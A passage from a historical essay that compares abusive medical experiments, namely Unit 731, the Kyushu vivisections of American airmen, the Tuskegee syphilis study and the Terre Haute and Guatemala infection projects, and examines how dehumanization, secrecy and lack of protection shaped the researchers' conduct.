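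Unit 731's researchers wrote "ape" to hide from readers that their subjects were human. They knew that their results were valuable because they came from human beings. To design a weapon, for example, the unit wanted to know what dose of a germ would infect half the people exposed to it. It infected prisoners with anthrax, plague, typhoid, cholera and other diseases to find out.

Secrecy is more ambiguous evidence of what they thought, because armies hide their weapons programmes anyway and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of biological weapons. Tsuneishi nevertheless says that the people involved knew the human experiments were inhumane, and that this was why the army needed secret units. What happened after the war supports him, though by then they were also afraid of prosecution. Ishii's group told the first American investigators about the bacterial bombs but hid that they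 had tested them on people. Kitano told Tsuneishi that the head of Japanese intelligence had instructed him to keep quiet about human experiments and about trials of the weapons.

### Eight airmen and a junior assistant

Some victims were not Chinese. In May and June 1945, the surgeon Fukujiro Ishiyama and his team at Kyushu Imperial University, in Japan, operated on eight American airmen from B-29 bombers. The regional army command had decided to execute the men and handed them over to the surgeons. According to Tsuchiya, the surgeons removed lungs, a stomach and half of a liver, and tested diluted brine as a substitute for blood. All eight men died during the operations.

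In the other case, Shinozuka testified that his friend Mitsuo Hirakawa, a fellow junior assistant at Unit 731, caught plague, and that the unit put him in the special prison and dissected him alive. This is one man's account, published almost 60 years after the event. If it is accurate, once a Japanese colleague had an infection the researchers wanted to study, they did to him what they did to the "logs".

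The eight airmen and Hirakawa were all in the army's custody when the doctors got hold of them, and nobody outside could intervene. Contempt for the Chinese explains neither case, and contempt for enemies could explain the treatment of the airmen but not of Hirakawa.

### Tsuchiya's explanations

In *Why Japanese doctors performed human experiments in China 1933-1945*, Tsuchiya (2000) attributes the killings to the war, contempt for other peoples, the belief that the captives had to die anyway, and secrecy. He argues that few doctors refused because they faced wartime pressure and orders from their professors, and because Ishii's laboratories were very attractive places to work.

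War provided the captives and a cause that seemed to justify anything, but it cannot fully explain the abuses. Harris points out that Japan had treated Russian prisoners humanely in the Russo-Japanese War, and German prisoners in the First World War. He thinks the difference was a nationalistic racism that spread through the armed forces from the 1920s. Militarists came to regard other Asians, and most Westerners, as not truly human.

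Suenaga's comparison of how Japanese doctors behaved in Japan and in Manchuria offers a way to test this. Her main subject is a medical college that a Japanese railway company founded in the Manchurian city of Mukden in 1911, 20 years before the invasion. In Japan, researchers had to wait 24 hours after a death before dissecting the body, and they needed the consent of any relatives they could find. Tokyo Imperial University wanted 280 bodies a year for its anatomy classes but got only 127 in 1920. Students in Mukden had no such shortage. They used the bodies of people who had frozen to death, and some dug up Chinese graves, for which their teachers praised them.

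Hospitals in both Japan and Mukden also had "patients for academic use", who received free or cheap treatment in return for serving in teaching and research. Newspapers in Japan attacked the system there as cruel. In Mukden, the college's rules barred these patients from refusing experiments by medical students, and Suenaga finds no evidence of public criticism.

The doctors had the same training in both places, so training cannot account for the difference. The patients differed, and so did the protection they had. The Chinese patients were both looked down on and unable to complain, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effects of contempt and lack of protection. But people in Japan who accepted treatment on these terms were presumably poor and not much respected either, and they at least had newspapers to take up their case. This suggests that the loss of protection explains much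 of the difference. Nationality still affected the choice of subjects. Kawashima testified that Manchuria suited Unit 731 because the unit could experiment there on large numbers of people who were not Japanese, and because the climate matched that of the Soviet territory where the army expected to use the weapons.

In a lecture in Tokyo in 1939, the geneticist Mamoru Oguma claimed, as German doctors also did, that the captives would die anyway. He had wanted fresh testicular tissue to settle whether men have 47 chromosomes or 48 (the correct number is 46). He told his audience that he had thought of using captured bandits "because they will eventually be executed". He then waited in Mukden for a suitable arrest. He refused to say how he had obtained the tissue, but Suenaga infers that at least one man was alive when the surgeons removed it. If Oguma remembered his reasoning correctly, he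 had this excuse in mind before the tissue was taken, and it helped lead him to act.

Secrecy is the weakest of the four. Tsuchiya argues that behind closed doors researchers lost their ordinary sense of humanity and did not have to worry about medical ethics, but some of the earlier work in Manchuria was published. In 1934 Hisao Kubo, a pathologist at the Mukden college, published "Dissecting 12 Bodies in Two Hours" in a Tokyo medical journal. The article was about prisoners whose bodies he had requested when he heard they would be executed. Two years later Kameo Tasaki, also from the college, reported injecting a healthy "bandit" with material carrying a sexually transmitted disease a few days before the man's execution. Other doctors could read these reports, and Suenaga finds that nobody denounced them. Doctors disclosed less as the work got worse. Anatomists at the college, who probably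 dissected living men in 1942 and 1943, did not say in their papers how their subjects had died.

Tsuchiya's explanations for the lack of refusals are more convincing. The head professor of a Japanese medical department controlled the career of everyone in it, and disobeying him could end that career. Hisato Yoshimura, who ran Unit 731's frostbite experiments, went there in 1938 because his professor told him to. Ishii gave the professors research equipment in return for their best students. The unit had an annual budget of 10 million yen, half of it for research, and offered good pay and the best laboratories in Japan. Harris adds that its recruiters showed audiences at leading universities photographs and films of human experiments, so at least some recruits knew what they were joining.

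This explains why doctors took part, but not how the victims were chosen. It also doesn't account for Kubo and Oguma, who went looking for prisoners on their own initiative.

Some evidence suggests that the doctors came to mind the suffering less, though repetition may have caused this more than any label did. Army hospitals in China used captives to train new surgeons, who took out healthy appendixes, shot the captives to practise removing bullets, and finally killed them. Nobody required the trainees to avoid needless harm. Tsuchiya concludes that the main purpose was to harden the trainees. Harris quotes a man who had performed vivisections as saying that he felt very bad at first but "after a few operations I got used to it". He was evidently aware enough of his victims' suffering to be upset by it at first.

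### The American bargain

When the Soviet Union invaded Manchuria in August 1945, the unit killed its remaining prisoners, blew up the main building and fled to Japan with its data. The American occupation authorities did not open a criminal investigation. In September 1945 Murray Sanders, an officer from the US Army's biological warfare programme, asked General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters to promise Ishii and his researchers immunity in return for information. According to Tsuchiya, the Americans did not yet know that the data came from human beings.

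In 1947 the Soviet Union, which had learned about the experiments from captured members of the unit, asked to question Ishii. American investigators interviewed the researchers again, who this time confirmed that they had experimented on people. The American promise not to prosecute them was now embarrassing, because the United States was prosecuting German doctors at Nuremberg for the same kind of crime. In August 1947, the month of the verdict in the doctors' trial, a committee in Washington concluded that the data's importance to national security would "far outweigh" the value of a prosecution. It recommended keeping the information in intelligence channels and out of any war crimes case.

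Edwin Hill, who led the last of the American inquiries, reported in December that the United States could not have obtained such results in its own laboratories "because of scruples attached to human experimentation". He put the cost of getting the results from the Japanese at 250,000 yen, "a mere pittance" beside what the research had cost. Hill plainly understood that the subjects were human, since he wanted the data for that reason. In the passages Tsuchiya quotes, neither his remark nor the committee's conclusion depends on ranking the victims as lesser. The officials had to choose between justice for people already dead and an advantage over the Soviet Union.

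Ishii died of cancer in 1959 without facing charges. Many of his colleagues took posts in medical schools, hospitals and national institutes. Yoshimura published his frostbite research in English in a Japanese journal in the early 1950s. He described about 100 of his subjects as "laboratory workers, students, soldiers and laborers", and reported testing a baby from the third day after its birth.

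The United States did prosecute the Kyushu surgeons. In 1948 an American military tribunal in Yokohama sentenced two army officers and three university doctors to death for killing the eight airmen, but the authorities later reduced the sentences and executed nobody. American officials may have treated the cases differently because they cared more about eight Americans than about 3,000 people who were mostly Chinese, but it could also be because the surgeons had no biological weapons data to offer.

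## The Tuskegee study of untreated syphilis

The men in the Tuskegee study were American citizens, most of them poor sharecroppers or tenant farmers in Macon County, Alabama. They lived at home, whereas the German and Japanese doctors used people in custody. The US Public Health Service followed the men from 1932 to 1972 to see what untreated syphilis did to Black men.

Syphilis is a bacterial infection that spreads mainly through sex. After the first sores and rashes it usually becomes latent, sometimes for decades, and the patient feels well. In some people it later damages the heart, the major blood vessels or the brain. *Broadening Core Research Ethics Principles* (Jean‐Pierre, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study included 600 men, 399 of them with syphilis. The rest were an uninfected comparison group. *Racism and Research* (Brandt, 1978) reports that 74 of the men were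 still alive in 1972, and that at least 28, perhaps more than 100, had died directly of syphilis. Brandt, a historian, worked from the investigators' letters in the National Archives, and those letters are the source of most of the evidence here about their motives.

The men in the infected group already had syphilis when they joined the study, except for any members of the comparison group who caught it later and whom the researchers then moved into the infected group. The researchers did not infect the men, although many people believe they did. The Service harmed them by lying to them about treatment and keeping them away from it. *Global Health Perspectives on Race in Research* describes a project in Guatemala in which the Service did infect people on purpose. John Cutler led that project before he co-wrote a paper on the Tuskegee men.

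### "Almost a different disease"

Some American doctors had long believed that syphilis took a different course in Black people. Powell, a Mississippi doctor, claimed in *Syphilis in the Negro, as Differing from Syphilis in the White Race* (1878) that the late damage to skin, bones and nerves "rarely, if ever" occurred in Black patients. He had found nothing in print on the subject and relied on what colleagues told him. He also thought the disease responded much better to treatment in Black patients than in white ones.

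Brandt shows that by the early twentieth century many doctors held almost the opposite view. They thought that promiscuity had made syphilis rampant among Black people, and that treating it was hopeless because patients would stop coming once they felt well. One of them, Thomas Murrell, speculated that syphilis and tuberculosis together might be "the end of the negro problem". A reader could conclude from either view that there was little point in treating syphilis.

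White patients had also gone without treatment. Between 1890 and 1910 Caesar Boeck, who ran a clinic in Oslo, withheld treatment from almost 2,000 people with syphilis because he believed that the mercury ointment then in use did no good. The clinic ended this practice once an effective arsenic drug became widely available. His successor later traced 473 of the patients and found that about 28% had recovered on their own. He estimated that as many as 70% of people with syphilis went through life without trouble from it, but recognised that it was dangerous for the rest. Researchers could keep learning from these patients without leaving anyone else untreated. *The Oslo Study of Untreated Syphilis* (Gjestland, 1955) re-examined the same material decades later.

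J. E. Moore, a leading American specialist, drew on the Oslo study in his 1933 textbook, where he wrote that treatment cut the risk of relapse, progression or death in latent syphilis from 25–30% to about 5%. He called the Oslo study a "never-to-be-repeated human experiment". But he also advised the Service on the Tuskegee study, telling it that the work would be "of immense value" because, he said, syphilis in Black patients was "in many respects almost a different disease".

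This belief weakened the scientific case for the study. If the disease was so different in Black men, observing them would reveal little about anyone else, and if it was much the same, the Oslo study had already shown what happened without treatment. The Surgeon General, H. S. Cumming, still hoped the results would bear on whether latent syphilis needed treatment at all, and his letter did not limit that question to Black patients.

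O. C. Wenger, a Service doctor who worked on the study, had decided in advance that it would "emphasize those differences" between the races. This weakens the defence that nobody knew whether the racial difference was real and that the study would find out. The first results, published in 1936, also showed that the disease was dangerous to the men. Only 16% of the infected group had no sign of ill health, against 61% of the comparison group. Ten years later the researchers reported that the share of men who had died was nearly twice as large in the infected group as in the comparison group. Vernal Cave, a Black physician on the panel that later investigated the study, said that the researchers "proved a point, then proved a point, then proved a point".

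### Recruiting by promising treatment

The Service had good reason to know that the men would accept treatment. In 1929 the Julius Rosenwald Fund, a charity, paid for the Service to measure how common syphilis was among Black people in the rural South and to explore mass treatment. Macon County had the highest rate of the six counties surveyed, and the survey concluded that mass treatment was feasible. After the economy collapsed, nobody acted on this. In 1932 Taliaferro Clark, who had written the survey report and headed the Service's venereal disease division, decided that Macon was a "ready-made situation" for research. He blamed the lack of treatment partly on poverty and a shortage of doctors, but he also claimed that Black people were unintelligent and promiscuous, and that this made them indifferent to treatment.

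Clark sent Raymond Vonderlehr to Tuskegee that September for a project planned to last six months. When Vonderlehr asked only for men over 25, none came, because they suspected they were being examined for the army. So he had to test large numbers of women and other people he didn't want, and the Service had promised the county health board that it would treat any infected people it left out of the study. About 20% of those tested had syphilis, compared with the 35% the Service had expected, and far more of the infected people than expected had already sought treatment. Clark complained about the cost of treating so many people. Vonderlehr replied that with another 100 to 200 cases he could stop testing "useless individuals".

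So the Service was treating infected Black people in Macon County while it withheld treatment from their neighbours. It did so reluctantly, but the difference between the two groups was that one had to remain untreated for the study.

Vonderlehr found that men would take part only if he offered treatment. The doctors told them they had "bad blood", a local name for syphilis, and promised free care. Most received mercury ointment, which did not work. Some younger men apparently received inadequate doses of an arsenic drug. Vonderlehr asked Clark for more supplies because the men cared much more about the medicine than about being examined. He wrote that he wanted to hide the study's main purpose from them.

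The last step was a spinal tap, in which a doctor drew fluid through a needle in the lower back to look for syphilis in the nervous system. The procedure can be painful and cause complications, and it did nothing for the patient. Clark left it until the end so that men who had been through it would not discourage the others. The Service's letter invited each man to his "last chance for special free treatment".

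The study might have ended there, but in 1933 Vonderlehr proposed following the men for another five to ten years. Wenger agreed and wrote that "we have no further interest in these patients until they die". The investigators now wanted autopsies, which required the men to die in the Tuskegee Institute's hospital. Wenger warned that the men would leave the county if they learned that free hospital care meant a post-mortem. The Service gave the hospital's Black director, Eugene Dibble, a government appointment, partly because Wenger expected this to make the men trust him.

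From 1935 the Milbank Memorial Fund, a New York foundation, paid about $50 towards each man's burial, which mattered a great deal to poor families. Eunice Rivers, a Black nurse who worked on the study for all forty years, gave the men tonic and aspirin, drove them to examinations and asked their families to permit autopsies. Later letters told the men that a doctor was coming to see whether "the treatment" had improved their health, although the Service had provided no real treatment since the first six months.

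### Keeping treatment away

The deception worked only as long as other doctors didn't treat the men. In 1934 Vonderlehr asked local Black physicians not to treat them, and the Service sent lists of the subjects to doctors across the county and asked them to refer the men back. In the early 1940s it warned Alabama's health department not to treat the men when a mobile clinic came to Tuskegee. In 1941 the army drafted some of the men and ordered them to begin treatment. The Service gave the draft board the names of 256 men to exempt, and the board complied.

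Penicillin became the standard treatment by the early 1950s. By 1952 almost 30% of the infected men had received some on their own, but only 7.5% had received an adequate amount. Vonderlehr hoped that antibiotics had not "interfered too much" with the study. In a 1955 article, the investigators attributed the men's low use of penicillin to their "stoicism" and suspicion of hospitals. They did not mention that the men thought government doctors were already treating them.

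*Untreated Syphilis in the Male Negro*, another of the investigators' papers from the 1950s, examined the men's life expectancy and praised the national programme to control syphilis. Annual deaths from the disease had fallen by about 41% between 1939 and 1948. The investigators plainly knew how the rest of the country was benefiting from the programme. By 1950, Wenger had conceded that the study had "contributed to their ailments and shortened their lives".

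The study was also poor research. In *Untreated Syphilis in the Male Negro*, a separate paper with the same main title, Olansky, Simpson and Schuman examined the men's backgrounds to see whether something other than syphilis explained the differences in illness and death. That was a sensible check, but many of the "untreated" men had received some treatment. Benedek (1978) adds in *The ‘Tuskegee Study’ of syphilis* that the investigators failed to discuss other syphilis studies relevant to their results.

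### The 1969 review and the end of the study

The Service published its findings in medical journals every few years. Mead Jasperse and Kelly (2023) point out in *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* that the study was not the work of a rogue group acting in secret. The articles did not reveal how the Service had recruited the subjects, but unlike Unit 731's "ape" papers, they disclosed who the subjects were and that they were untreated. Even so, Brandt finds no significant protest from the medical profession in forty years.

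Officials discussed race at a meeting in 1965, and the minutes read: "Racial issue was mentioned briefly. Will not affect the study." The suggested reply to questions, also in the minutes, was that therapy could no longer help the men and that they were getting better medical care than they would otherwise have had. In 1966 the Surgeon General issued ethical guidelines for research, but the Service did not review the study under them.

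Peter Buxtun, who investigated venereal disease cases for the Service, complained about the study in 1966 (BlackAmericaWeb, *Little Known Black History Fact*, 2014). Synapse's *Whistleblower Describes Tragic Study* (2024) says he compared it to the Nazi experiments. For three years the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency by then responsible for the study, defended its value to him and warned that publicity would increase racial tension.

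In 1969 a group of physicians met at the CDC to decide whether to end the study. One argued for ending it and treating the men, but the rest preferred to continue. J. Lawton Smith told the meeting, "You will never have another study like this; take advantage of it." James Lucas, a senior official in the venereal disease branch, admitted in a memorandum that nothing learned from the study would "prevent, find, or cure a single case of infectious syphilis", but he recommended continuing it. By then the officials claimed little benefit for other patients, and valued the study because it was rare and already under way.

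Buxtun went to law school and tried without success to interest lawyers in the case. In 1972 he persuaded an Associated Press reporter to pursue the story, and the agency's Jean Heller wrote the article that made it a national scandal. The government appointed a panel of nine people, five of them Black. On its advice, the Assistant Secretary for Health ended the study that November, in a document the National Archives lists as Duval (1972), *Memorandum Terminating the Tuskegee Syphilis Study*. The survivors and families received a settlement in 1974, and President Clinton apologised in 1997.

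Congress held hearings in 1973, and the next year it passed a law creating a national commission on human research. The commission's Belmont Report followed in 1979, according to the Online Ethics Center's *The Tuskegee Syphilis Study*. *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research* (Salhia and Olaiya, 2020) summarises the report's three principles. Researchers must respect people's autonomy and give extra protection to those who have less of it, keep harm low and benefits high, and choose subjects fairly, so that nobody systematically selects people by race or class. The 1974 law, which came eight years after a law to protect research animals, also led to the committees that must now approve research on human beings in advance.

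### The dispute over racism and the medicine of the time

Some doctors defended the study soon after it ended. R. H. Kampmeier argued that knowledge of how to treat latent syphilis was limited in 1932, and that by 1950 penicillin would not have helped these men. Others said the men were lucky to have escaped toxic arsenic drugs. The drugs were toxic, but standard textbooks still recommended them, and in 1932 the Service itself published a paper by Moore and six other experts arguing strongly for treating latent cases. Vonderlehr was well placed to know the effects of the treatment he was withholding, because he reported in *Cooperative Clinical Studies of the Treatment of Syphilis in the United States* on an effort by five American clinics to measure the results of treatment in early and late syphilis.

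Kampmeier's point about penicillin is more plausible for some of the men, since killing the bacteria cannot repair a badly damaged heart. But it doesn't explain why the Service withheld penicillin from all of them, and Brandt found no evidence that the Service even considered giving it. And if the drug was useless to the men, Vonderlehr had no reason to worry that it might interfere with the study.

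In *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, the physician Robert White (2020) makes different corrections, noting that some men did receive penicillin and that doctors across the country used "bad blood" as an ordinary term for syphilis. He also quotes the certificates the Service gave the men in 1958 for "25 years of active participation in the Tuskegee medical research study". He is right that the phrase "bad blood" was not in itself a lie, but using an ordinary name for the disease does not excuse falsely telling the men that they were being treated for it. The certificates came 25 years late, and the wording White quotes does not mention that the research depended on leaving the men untreated.

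White also stresses that Black-run institutions took part, including the Tuskegee Institute and its hospital. Brandt accepts that Dibble and the Institute's head, R. R. Moton, understood the experiment and supported it. Other Black staff did not understand it. Joshua Williams, an intern who helped take blood in 1932, later said he had thought it was a service to the community. Brandt believes Rivers did not fully understand the dangers. That may be true of her early years, but she was a named author of a 1955 paper on the men's condition, and it is hard to believe she still knew little by then.

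Brandt's claim that Black participation only demonstrates the power of racist assumptions is hasty, because he would presumably have counted an all-white staff as evidence of racism too. Dibble and Moton may have wanted federal support for a Black hospital, or hoped the research would lead to treatment. The historian Susan Reverby writes much more about these Black professionals, especially Rivers, in her later work on the study. Their involvement makes it unlikely that simple contempt motivated everyone who took part, but it doesn't clear the white officials who designed the study, whose letters contain plenty of contempt.

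### What the letters support

Brandt says there can be "little doubt" that the researchers regarded the men as less than human. Wenger used a racial slur for them and wrote that they had "no conception of time". Clark called them "very ignorant and easily influenced". But the doctors predicted quite accurately what the men wanted and what would frighten them away, and they lied because they expected the men to refuse if they knew the truth. Their letters fit a narrower kind of dehumanization, in which they denied the men's agency but not their capacity to feel.

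There is less evidence that the doctors failed to notice suffering. Jean‐Pierre and colleagues describe how the nineteenth-century surgeon James Marion Sims operated on enslaved Black women without anaesthetic and justified it by the false belief that they felt less pain. The letters Brandt quotes contain no such claim about the Tuskegee men. One doctor reported that most of the men who had had a spinal tap shook their heads violently at the idea of another. The doctors saw the distress but seem to have minded it very little.

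Race clearly affected the choice of subjects. The study was about Black men by design, and Moore supported it despite having called the Oslo study "never-to-be-repeated". He may have meant only that nobody would get such an opportunity again, but if so, he readily changed his mind when the patients were Black. The Oslo study shows that doctors could leave white patients untreated too, although Boeck believed he was sparing them a useless drug.

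The men lost their protection because the Service kept others from treating them. American law at the time did not specifically protect any research subjects, white or Black. The army was ready to treat these men, the mobile clinic might have done so, and local doctors could have, but the Service stopped all three by identifying the men as its subjects. Poverty and poor schooling made it harder for the men to discover this, and racism contributed a lot to both.

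The usual excuse was that the men would never have been treated anyway. German and Japanese doctors said something similar about prisoners who were going to die. At Tuskegee the belief was more than an excuse at first, because it helped to start the study. By the spring of 1933 Clark had read Vonderlehr's reports that more people than expected had already sought treatment and that the recruits were eager for it. The Service still extended the study that summer. In 1974 Charles Barnett, a doctor at Stanford, was still calling the lack of treatment "an established fact".

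## The Guatemala experiments and their American counterpart

In 1943, eleven years into the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service began trying to infect prisoners in Indiana with gonorrhoea. Its doctors used only volunteers and told them about the risks. From 1946 to 1948 some of the same doctors worked in Guatemala, where they exposed 1,308 people to syphilis, gonorrhoea or chancroid, a bacterial disease that causes ulcers. No record shows that they asked any of these people for consent.

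The fullest account of both projects is *Ethically Impossible* (2011), by the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues. The Commission, which advised President Obama, reviewed more than 125,000 pages of original records. But much of the evidence on Guatemala comes from one man, John Cutler, who ran the work there. His notes and letters from the time are better evidence than his final reports, which he wrote several years later and which sometimes contradict them.

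### Volunteers at Terre Haute

Military doctors wanted a better way to prevent gonorrhoea. Servicemen were supposed to inject a silver compound into the penis after sex, but nobody knew whether it worked. Joseph Moore, the syphilis specialist who had advised on the Tuskegee study, expected the armed forces to lose seven million working days a year to gonorrhoea. In late 1942 he sought support for a plan by two other researchers to infect men deliberately and test new preventives on them.

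A. N. Richards, who chaired the government's wartime committee on medical research, insisted on volunteers who understood the risks and had signed a statement saying so. Moore's subcommittee recommended prisoners, because a prison could keep them away from women for six months and already had medical facilities. It ruled out soldiers, partly because the forces could not spare them, and patients in psychiatric institutions, on the grounds that it was "clearly undesirable" to experiment on people who could not consent.

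The planners drafted a waiver that used slang such as "clap", explained how the doctors would apply the bacteria, and warned that treatment did not work for everybody. Officials then worried whether the experiment was legal and how the public would react. James Paullin, president of the American Medical Association, supported the science but voted against the project because he feared the details would reach "a very unscrupulous lawyer". Vannevar Bush, who headed wartime research, approved it in March 1943, after the Attorney General agreed that the problem was political rather than legal. Raymond Vonderlehr, who had recruited the Tuskegee men by promising them treatment, helped arrange the Service's part in it.

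Cutler, then 28, worked at the prison in Terre Haute under John Mahoney, who directed the Service's venereal disease laboratory on Staten Island, New York. The Commission counted 241 prisoners who took part, all of whom were supposed to be at least 21. Each received $100 (about $1,300 in 2011 dollars, based on the Commission's conversion of another wartime sum), a certificate and a letter to the parole board. James Bennett, the director of federal prisons, had told the researchers not to promise anyone a shorter sentence. The money may still have made it hard for some men to refuse, but according to the researchers' own published account, the prisoners understood what they were agreeing to.

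The doctors tried many strains and doses of the bacteria but could not infect men reliably enough to test a preventive. Mahoney stopped the work in July 1944, after ten months, and the team published the failure in January 1946.

### Infecting people in Guatemala

Cutler credited the idea of working in Guatemala to Juan Funes, a Guatemalan doctor who had spent a year at the Staten Island laboratory. Sex work was legal in Guatemala, but sex workers had to attend clinics for inspection, and Funes supervised the main clinic. The researchers planned to have infected women have sex with men in the central prison, and then to test whether a new chemical wash protected the men from syphilis.

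In February 1946 a committee chaired by Moore, with Mahoney as a member, recommended funding the project. Its minutes referred to "human volunteers". The Surgeon General, Thomas Parran, approved a grant of $110,450 to the Pan American Sanitary Bureau, an international health agency, which sponsored the work.

The researchers never carried out the planned test of the wash in the prison. Instead, between February 1947 and October 1948, they ran a loosely connected series of experiments in the army, the prison and the national psychiatric hospital, often starting a new one before they knew the results of the last. The Commission reconstructed the following numbers from Cutler's papers.

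| Group | People exposed | People with a record of some treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soldiers | 558 | 242 |
| Psychiatric patients | 486 | 328 |
| Prisoners | 219 | 92 |
| Sex workers | 6 | 0 |
| Not specified | 39 | 16 |
| Total | 1,308 | 678 |

About half of the people exposed had some recorded treatment: 388 of 688 for syphilis, 237 of 582 for gonorrhoea and 131 of 133 for chancroid. Some of the others may never have been infected. The Commission could count how many people were exposed, but the tests used at the time did not allow it to count how many were infected. It also could not tell whether the treatment had been adequate.

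The figure of six sex workers is probably too low, because Cutler mentions 12 in his own report on gonorrhoea. He did not consider the women subjects, although he infected several of them to infect men. A woman named Maria Luisa went to Funes's hospital in March 1947 and tested positive for gonorrhoea. Funes referred her to Cutler, who paid her $25 two days later to have sex with seven men. Over the following year the researchers infected her 11 times, and she had 105 sexual contacts while infected. There is no evidence that they treated her during the experiments.

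The researchers also ran diagnostic tests on 5,128 people to find out which blood tests for syphilis were reliable. These people included 1,384 children from an orphanage, a school and several rural areas. Doctors took spinal fluid from 49 of the orphans. The Commission found no record that anyone deliberately infected these children, although the youngest recorded age in the exposure experiments was ten. Altogether, Cutler's papers and the related articles identify 5,540 people.

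By Cutler's count, only five of the 93 soldiers exposed to gonorrhoea through sex caught it, even though one woman had sex with eight soldiers in 71 minutes. The researchers therefore began rubbing pus into men's urethras. In one version they pushed a swab about half an inch inside and rubbed hard enough to hurt, which infected almost every man who was not given a preventive. In the psychiatric hospital they scraped the skin of men's penises and applied material containing syphilis. They also injected syphilis into the spinal fluid of seven women through the back of the skull. One lost the use of her legs for more than two months.

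Cutler recorded 83 deaths during the experiments and blamed most of them on tuberculosis and the use of patients who were already ill. The Commission could not establish how many of these deaths the experiments caused.

One of the dead was Berta, a psychiatric patient whose age and original illness are unknown. In February 1948 the researchers injected syphilis into her left arm. She developed lesions on her arms and legs, and her skin began to waste away, but the researchers did not treat her until three months after the injection. On 23 August Cutler wrote that she seemed about to die. The same day he put pus from a man with gonorrhoea into her eyes, urethra and rectum, and infected her with syphilis again. Within days her eyes had filled with pus and she was bleeding from the urethra. She died on 27 August.

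Cutler knew about Berta's condition, because he wrote it down. It is less clear what he hoped to learn from her. The gonorrhoea experiments at the hospital apparently tested no preventive or treatment, and a dying woman could not be followed for long. He may have thought infecting her no longer mattered, but that is a guess.

### What the researchers told people

In August 1946, soon after arriving, Cutler wrote to Richard Arnold, a senior colleague at the Staten Island laboratory. He said that Joseph Spoto, another Service doctor, had advised against explaining the experiments to the Indigenous prisoners because "they are only confused by explanations". Cutler added that paying the men would cost much less than planned.

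The following January, Cutler described to Mahoney how they would prevent suspicion in the prison. They would present the work as a disease prevention programme for everyone, use a placebo where needed, and bring in some uninfected women along with the infected ones. At the psychiatric hospital, Cutler told patients and most of the staff that the infections were a new treatment using serum and then penicillin, and wrote that "this double talk keeps me hopping at times".

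Arnold disliked the plan to use psychiatric patients. In April 1947 he wrote to Cutler that they could not consent and did not know what was going on. He also warned that "some goody organization" might find out and make trouble, and saw no need for the eventual report to say where the work had been done. The Commission interprets the letter as mainly expressing worry about criticism, which seems right, though Arnold mentioned consent first.

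By June, Cutler was worried that people in Guatemala were talking. He asked to send his detailed reports only to Mahoney and to give the Pan American Sanitary Bureau "the barest summaries". Mahoney later decided not to seek a new grant, partly because it would require a progress report. The researchers published their blood testing results but never published the infection experiments directly.

In his final report on syphilis, dated 1955, Cutler also gave some kinder reasons than he had in his letters. He wrote that the project supplied much-needed drugs for patients with epilepsy. But in February 1948 he had told Mahoney that they were providing the drug "out of self interest", because the hospital's existing treatment was damaging patients' veins and making it hard to take blood. This excuse clearly came after the decision, but it relies on a supposed benefit to the patients and doesn't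 involve a claim that they were worth less.

### "Ethically impossible"

On 27 April 1947 Waldemar Kaempffert, the science editor of the *New York Times*, reported that Harry Eagle and two colleagues had prevented syphilis in rabbits by giving them penicillin shortly after exposure. To find out quickly whether this worked in people, he wrote, someone would have to "shoot living syphilis germs into human bodies". He called this "ethically impossible" and said the answer might take years.

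When the article appeared, the doctors in Guatemala had been exposing soldiers to gonorrhoea for ten weeks. Thirteen days later, on 10 May, they began exposing prisoners to syphilis, and within a few more days they were injecting people with it.

Cutler told Mahoney about the article. He did not dispute it, but concluded that they should limit the work to people "who can be trusted not to talk". Eagle seems to have had no objection to such experiments. He sat on the committee that had approved the Guatemala grant, and in May of that year Mahoney heard that Eagle was about to complain to the Surgeon General about being kept out of the project. Kaempffert's phrase therefore shows what an informed journalist thought and what Cutler expected the public to think, but not what every leading syphilis researcher thought.

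### The same doctors with two populations

| | Terre Haute, 1943–44 | Guatemala, 1946–48 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subjects | 241 American prisoners | 1,308 soldiers, psychiatric patients, prisoners and sex workers |
| Consent | Volunteers, informed of the purpose and risks | No record of consent, and several deliberate deceptions |
| Treatment | Draft waiver described it and its limits | Some recorded treatment for 678 people |
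| Secrecy | Hidden from other prisoners, but results published | Hidden from the public and many colleagues; infection results never published directly |
| Approval | Wartime research agency and prison director, with advice from the Attorney General | Public Health Service committees, the Surgeon General and Guatemalan officials |

Of all these programmes, the two projects come closest to a controlled test of how classing people as lesser affects the way researchers treat them. Differences in conduct between German and Japanese doctors, or between a clinic in Oslo and one in Alabama, may come from the doctors themselves. But Cutler and Mahoney worked on both of these projects, three years apart and with much the same aim, and Moore and Parran supported both. Ignorance of informed consent, or of how to obtain it, can't explain the contrast.

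The Guatemala and Terre Haute experiments are hard to compare directly, because syphilis is more dangerous than gonorrhoea and the Guatemalan methods were often harsher. But the researchers also exposed 518 Guatemalan soldiers to gonorrhoea, the disease they had used at Terre Haute, and there is no evidence that those soldiers consented either. So the choice of disease cannot explain the whole difference between the two experiments.

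The failure at Terre Haute gave the researchers a reason to try other ways of infecting people, and volunteers might have refused the worst methods. But it did not force them to stop using volunteers altogether. In June 1947 Cutler suggested openly recruiting paid volunteers from the prison, and Mahoney replied that the budget could cover almost any fee. There is no evidence that they recruited volunteers this way.

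Distance and foreign jurisdiction are more serious complications. In February 1947 a Service malaria researcher told Cutler that Parran had asked about the project with "a merry twinkle" in his eye and had said, "we couldn't do such an experiment in this country". Parran may have been thinking of American law, newspapers or the subjects being Americans. The doctors tested the blood of 23 American servicemen in Guatemala but did not infect any of them. These men were as far from home as the doctors were, but they belonged to an army that would have noticed and objected. Their case therefore does not show whether they were spared because they were American or because the army protected them. Tuskegee does show that the Service could deceive Americans at home.

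Spoto's advice is the best evidence that ranking mattered. It came six months before the first deliberate infection, concerned one ethnic group, and led Cutler to plan to pay less and explain nothing. Mahoney also remarked after a visit that he did "not think much of the natives". But the researchers deceived the psychiatric patients too, and Arnold said he hesitated over them because they could not consent.

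The researchers seem to have been harsher to people who were less able to resist. The prisoners, many of them Indigenous, objected to repeated blood tests because they said they did not get enough food to replace the blood. Cutler dismissed them as "uneducated and superstitious", but their objections to blood tests and pain limited what he could do. He later wrote that he had shifted most of the work to the psychiatric hospital because the prison had become less attractive. That cannot be the whole explanation, because infections at the hospital began only three days after those at the prison. Still, the scraping and the injections into spinal fluid took place at the hospital. One man there ran out of the room and hid for several hours, but most patients had little chance of stopping anything.

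### The Guatemalan officials

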